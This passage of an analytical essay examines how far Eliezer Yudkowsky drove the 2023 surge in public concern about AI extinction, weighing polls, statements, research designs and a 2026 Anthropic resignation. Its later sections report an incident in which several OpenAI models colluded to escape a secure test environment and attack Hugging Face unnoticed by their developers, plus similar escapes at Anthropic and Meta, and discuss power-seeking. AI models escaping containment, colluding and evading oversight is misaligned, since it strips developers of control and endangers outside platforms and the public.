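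The interviews also bear on the remedies claim. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous signatory raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. Vardi was not much concerned with doomsday and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". Evidently a computer scientist could arrive at a severe remedy without accepting Yudkowsky's reasons. But Vardi and Isola were interviewed four to six weeks after the TIME article, which may have made such comparisons easier to voice.

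### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety stated in a single sentence that reducing the risk should be "a global priority". It avoided the disagreements that the pause letter had hidden by proposing no policy and giving no argument. According to HOLO, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

The statement was persuasive because of who signed it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed, although the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not. The Center also recruited professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, so the comparison with other disasters had some support from people who knew about them. After 30 May, a politician who wanted to mention extinction could cite the companies building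 the technology. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, one signatory describes showing a slide with the full text and selected names in almost every talk to business leaders, charities and government officials.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded the next day that the government was looking very carefully at the statement and that he had raised AI safety at the G7 summit. He had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, and the official account of that meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. He had therefore heard about the subject from the companies before the statement gave him an occasion to reassure the public about it.

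Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the statement, later said that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had not paid much attention to the word "extinction". The statement is still better evidence of expert concern about extinction than the pause letter, because the risk of extinction is its only subject.

### How the causes depended on one another

These causes built on one another. The pause letter called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then two weeks old. Yudkowsky wrote his article in response to the letter, and Doocy brought up both at the White House. When the Center for AI Safety introduced its statement at the end of May, it noted that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing AI's risks.

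Yudkowsky's TIME article depended on the pause letter more than the letter depended on the article. The letter would have appeared with the same names on it even without the article, and Doocy would probably still have asked about it. Without the letter, Yudkowsky would have had no six-month pause to reject, and TIME probably would not have published the same piece that week. He still contributed, but some of the credit for the article's impact belongs to the Future of Life Institute, and some to OpenAI.

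The Bankless interview is the exception, since it came early enough to influence the letter's organisers and signatories. But none of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec quote gives it as a reason.

### Yudkowsky's earlier writing

The chain goes back one step further, to Yudkowsky. On 3 February 2023, more than two weeks before the Bankless interview, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window", and called him "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

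If that is right, Yudkowsky helped bring about the company that released ChatGPT, despite trying to do the opposite, and so contributed to the event that did most to prepare the public for his argument. The post is evidence about his career before 2023, but not about the 2023 campaign.

Altman may not have meant the post entirely seriously. Smoking Robot presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had all but blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise and was likely to be annoyed by the compliment. But The Spectator's *The end is nigh* supports one of the details, as it also reports that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have existed without him. The New York Times (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs about the early race to build AI, and describes it as a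 story of "ambition, fear and money". Yudkowsky may have contributed to the fear, but Silicon Valley had plenty of ambition and money without him.

There is less evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the other organisers and signatories. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, organised a meeting in 2015 to bring together people who were already arguing about AI's dangers. The podcast episode *The Scouts* names Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the outsiders who had raised concerns, while researchers inside the field either ignored the question or felt threatened by it. So the community that produced the pause letter knew Yudkowsky's position eight years earlier. It also thought the argument between outsiders and insiders was going badly, which may be why the institute later worked so hard to get insiders' signatures.

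Yudkowsky's essays may also have influenced Amodei's decision to sign the extinction statement, by way of effective altruism. *Empire of AI* (2025) describes how effective altruism spread the same concern about rogue AI that had been part of OpenAI from the beginning. Amodei and his co-founders left to start Anthropic partly because they took the risk of catastrophe more seriously than Altman did. The Spectator calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind effective altruism. The link from Yudkowsky to Amodei is an inference from these two accounts, so it is weaker evidence than Altman's direct testimony.

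The strongest objection to the indirect route is that the idea is older than Yudkowsky. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Explaining his worry to Struckman and Kupiec, he cited Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics: "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for". The machine then optimises the literal request, with results nobody foresaw, which is the core of the alignment problem. Wiener died in 1964, fifteen years before Yudkowsky was born. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Film audiences had been watching computers turn on their makers since *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

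Much of Yudkowsky's work before 2023 kept the old idea of AI extinction risk in circulation. Some sources that seem independent are also connected to him. Bostrom, whose name British newspaper readers were far more likely to know, wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI with Yudkowsky and cites his work in *Superintelligence*. People who took the idea from Bostrom may have absorbed some of Yudkowsky's thinking without hearing of him, and a search of their interviews for his name would miss that influence.

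## Evidence that could separate his influence from the rest

Doocy's question at the White House is good evidence that Yudkowsky contributed, but researchers can't observe what would have happened in March 2023 without the TIME article. They have to rely on approximate comparisons, such as the same public before and after he spoke, or similar warnings from other people.

### Polls just before and after an event

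If Yudkowsky's TIME article changed public opinion, polls taken just after it should show more concern about AI extinction than polls taken just before. Finding no difference would be evidence against his influence, but only if the polls were large enough to detect one.

Two polls of randomly chosen people can differ by chance even when opinion has not changed. If about 46% of the public is concerned, as YouGov found in April 2023, and each poll samples n people, then 95 times in 100 the gap will be smaller than 1.96 × √(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 / n). That is 4.4 percentage points for two samples of 1,000, and about 1 point for two samples of 20,810, the size of YouGov's poll of 3 April. Two polls of 1,000 would miss a real shift of 4.4 points about half the time, because chance shrinks the measured gap as often as it widens it. The shift would have to be about 6 points for the polls to have a four-in-five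 chance of detecting it.

Real polls are less precise than this because their samples are not simple random ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, reports a design effect of 1.68, which means that the variance of its estimates is 68% higher than it would be for a simple random sample of the same size. With the same design effect, the threshold of 4.4 points would rise to 5.7.

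These shifts are large compared with the audience Yudkowsky reached directly. His interview with Lex Fridman had 1.8 million views. Even if each view had come from a different American adult, the viewers would have made up only about 0.7% of the country's adults. If the interview had persuaded all of them, two polls of 20,810 people would probably still have missed the change. Polls can detect his influence only if it spread well beyond his own audience, through news reports and conversation. A poll result showing no change could rule out a large national effect, but he could still have persuaded some people.

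Timing is a bigger problem than sample size. The pause letter and the TIME article both came out on 29 March, so even very large polls before and after that date would have measured their joint effect. A panel survey, which questions the same people twice, could compare people who had come across the article with people who had only heard of the letter. But people who read an article about human extinction may differ from people who don't, and some respondents would not know which document they had heard about.

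No known poll asked the same question shortly before and after that date. The book Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, would suit this kind of test better. A month before it came out, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans about the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. The natural comparison would be the same question asked again in October.

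### Tracing words and sources

An unusual phrase can identify where an idea came from. One phrase that could trace Yudkowsky's influence is his remark that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, treats this line as the one everybody remembers. Another is "Shut it all down". "Existential risk" would not work, because Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. If politicians who had never mentioned extinction began using Yudkowsky's phrases after March 2023, that would be evidence of his influence, but if they quoted the extinction statement or Hinton instead, that would be evidence against it.

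The scattered evidence so far points mostly to the influence of insiders. Fortune (2026) reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, he relied on the admissions of "the very people building this technology". *Today might be my last birthday*, a post by someone who lobbies governments about AI, lists things that make officials pay attention, including the extinction statement, Hinton, and important people's endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The endorsements may get officials' attention without the book's argument doing so.

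There is some direct evidence of influence on politicians. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, though he may have been worried about AI long before he read it. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner at which an elected official feared that AI could begin improving itself within three years and wipe out humanity. The official was blunter than the AI specialists at the table, but Soares does not identify the official or say where the fear came from. He also reports that members of Congress had praised the book privately but would not endorse it in public, so a search of speeches would miss some of its influence.

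The evidence for Yudkowsky's influence through the AI companies is stronger. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) says that a New York Times profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published that November, presents the work of Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as crucial to Amodei's view of the world. Émile Torres is a critic of the movements around Yudkowsky and so has little reason to flatter him. Transformer's *Book Review* calls Amodei an early acolyte of the movement that Yudkowsky helped to start. The link between Yudkowsky and Amodei, one of the extinction statement's most important signatories, therefore no longer rests on inference alone. But the link is to Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and Amodei had another source in Kurzweil, whose book on superhuman AI he was already telling a friend about in 2007.

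A tracing study should ask legislators and journalists, without suggesting any names, when they first took extinction seriously and what they had read or heard by then. It should check their answers against emails and speeches from the time. People may overstate Yudkowsky's influence on their thinking because he is better known now than he was in early 2023, or they may prefer to credit a Nobel laureate.

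### Experiments with the messenger and the demand

An experiment could randomly assign people to read the same warning under different names: Yudkowsky's, Hinton's, a company head's, or no name at all. It could also vary the demand, from annual safety reports to a worldwide shutdown backed by air strikes. Differences between the groups could then reveal the effect of the messenger or the demand. Evidence for Yudkowsky's influence would be that his version raised concern as much as Hinton's, or that the shutdown demand made readers more willing to accept a pause. It would count against him if his name added nothing, or if the mention of air strikes put readers off the whole subject. The experiment would answer only part of the question, because it would measure how persuasive he is but not how many people he reached in 2023.

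The demand matters because a movement's radicals can change support for its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Moderates can gain because they look reasonable by comparison, or lose because the public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

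This study is a good model for one on AI because it follows individuals and measures support for the moderates, rather than asking whether people like the radicals. A similar study could have tracked support for the pause letter among people who did and did not hear about Yudkowsky's article. Both designs are weaker than an experiment, because people are not assigned at random to hear about the protests or the article. The climate result also may not carry over to AI, because an article in TIME doesn't disrupt people's day as the protests did.

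Yudkowsky might not count a gain for the moderates as a success. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a LessWrong post, argues that reassuring moderates can weaken a warning. In its example, a cave is starting to collapse, and some explorers want to leave, some want to go deeper, and the moderates suggest helmets. A large rock falls, which might have persuaded everyone to turn back, but the moderates finally get the reckless explorers to wear helmets, and the group goes on. If the post is right, a study that found more support for safety reports after the TIME article might be evidence of failure. Testing the remedies claim therefore requires measuring support for the shutdown itself.

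Other people who worry about AI think extreme views repel the public. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The specialists said the movement's mistakes included "putting people off by pushing weird or extreme views" and advocating an unhelpful pause. Several criticised MIRI, and none of the MIRI staff the interviewer approached was available to reply. The interviews did not include outsiders, so these are informed guesses about how the public reacts.

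Soares holds the opposite view, and one of his examples shows why experiments are needed. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that required safety reports from AI companies, to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of his who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He concedes that the evidence fitted both views. The friend later found the 2025 book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

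The closest thing to a test of the argument itself is a Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave about the book that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, put counterarguments to him for 35 more before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

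One question used the wording of the extinction statement. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, a net change of two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The median estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from around 50% to around 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

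So the argument can shift the views of people willing to listen to it for an hour, especially newcomers. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and nearly all of them already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a national poll in July 2023. There was no control group, and the speaker was one of the researchers, not Yudkowsky. The second survey came straight after the event, when some people may have felt that they ought to have been persuaded.

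Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on message tests with a less willing audience, focus groups whose members used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In July the groups heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported. A handful of OpenAI models had worked together to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers noticing. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that the July groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible to conservatives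 as well.

Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The result still suggests that appeals to authority persuade some of the public less than the success of the extinction statement might imply. Participants in the first round also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared catastrophe. A politician could therefore win support for strict rules without mentioning extinction, so growing support for regulation is poor evidence that Yudkowsky's argument has spread.

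### The reception of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was Yudkowsky's second attempt to reach the general public, and this time no pause letter came out on the same day. A jump in public concern that autumn would have suggested that he could move opinion largely by himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached number eight on Apple's nonfiction chart and number two in Britain, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger thezvi. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) calls it an instant bestseller and lists admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Of the seven national security professionals Yudkowsky and Soares approached for endorsements, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, a better response than Soares had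 expected. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and famous people they didn't know seldom replied.

Reviewers close to the field were less impressed. Transformer had hoped for a book that would wake everyone up and concluded that this one would not. Asterisk complained that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retold a story Yudkowsky told online between 2005 and 2008.

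Polls don't clearly show a public response to the bestseller and its publicity tour. More Americans named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction in December 2025 than in April 2024, but well over a year of other AI news could also explain the increase. The following summer, few voters treated AI as a top issue. The book did not produce a surge of attention like that of spring 2023, which counts against the idea that Yudkowsky's advocacy was enough on its own the first time. His advocacy may have worked better in 2023 because ChatGPT was new, or because more people were hearing the argument for the first time. The second explanation has some support from the Harvard newcomers, whose views changed most.

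### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). Jan Leike's similar post drew 6.1 million in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Views don't measure how many people read a post or were persuaded by it, and X may have promoted the posts differently. But different promotion is unlikely to explain the hundredfold difference between Sharma's post and Coxon's seven months later.

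Yudkowsky wrote none of these posts, so attention to extinction risk can surge when someone else delivers the message. Whether the same was true in 2023 depends partly on why Coxon succeeded.

Seniority doesn't explain the reaction to Coxon, since Leike was more senior. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, which gave him an answer to the suspicion that he was advertising his employer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes much of the reaction to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon also made no demand as drastic as Yudkowsky's air strikes, and Forlini complains that he did not say what anyone should do. Leike and Sharma hadn't called for air strikes either, so the lack of a drastic demand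 doesn't by itself explain why Coxon's warning got more attention.

Recent incidents are a better explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer connects the stronger rhetoric to the Hugging Face attack and to similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta, all of which came after Sharma's warning. The focus groups also support this explanation, because hearing about the Hugging Face attack made catastrophe plausible to participants whom company heads had not convinced. But a few weeks before Coxon resigned, most of those participants had never heard of the attack. It may have mainly influenced the researchers, journalists and politicians who passed on Coxon's warning.

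Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. Several pollsters found that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma's post was fading. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The timing fits, and people who already resented AI companies had a reason to share an accusation against them. But people can resent an electricity bill without believing that AI will cause extinction, and AI was still a minor issue for most voters some months after the backlash began. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it because they find it plausible. Small accidents can decide which post starts one. If that happened here, we can infer little about Coxon from the size of the audience,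 and perhaps equally little about Yudkowsky from the attention he received in 2023.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. The Wall Street Journal's report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, doesn't mention any such effort. Coxon gave several interviews, and Gizmodo (2026) describes the suspicion he met, but he didn't need an organiser to find interviewers because his post had been seen 100 million times. Messages from before 8 September in which people planned the promotion would support Torres's claim.

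The political response is also hard to credit to Coxon alone. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the resignation, but Sanders's bill to pause AI development may have come first. To Vima reports that Sanders introduced the bill the week before the resignation, while Fortune reports that he promised, the day after the resignation, to introduce it soon.

In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball points out that Coxon's claims were old and mentions Bostrom, Hawking and the 2025 book among the precedents. He mostly blames the AI industry, which he thinks has "groomed" the public to defer to its experts. Torres gives Yudkowsky a pivotal role in developing and popularising AI safety. Neither account explains the jump between February and September, because almost all of the groundwork, laid over years, was already there when Sharma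 resigned.

Earlier work by Yudkowsky and his circle may explain how people interpreted events once they were paying attention. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation recalls reading Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" in 2022 and finding it convincing but not quite real. The same person found the 2025 book increasingly silly, especially the idea that an AI under test would decide to escape. After the Hugging Face attack, they wrote that instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to gain power and resources, no longer seemed theoretical. The incident changed their mind, but Yudkowsky and his circle had taught them what to look for. People outside the field drew on films instead. When Engagious told its focus groups about the attack, acknowledging in the script how much it sounded like Hollywood, they brought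 up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.
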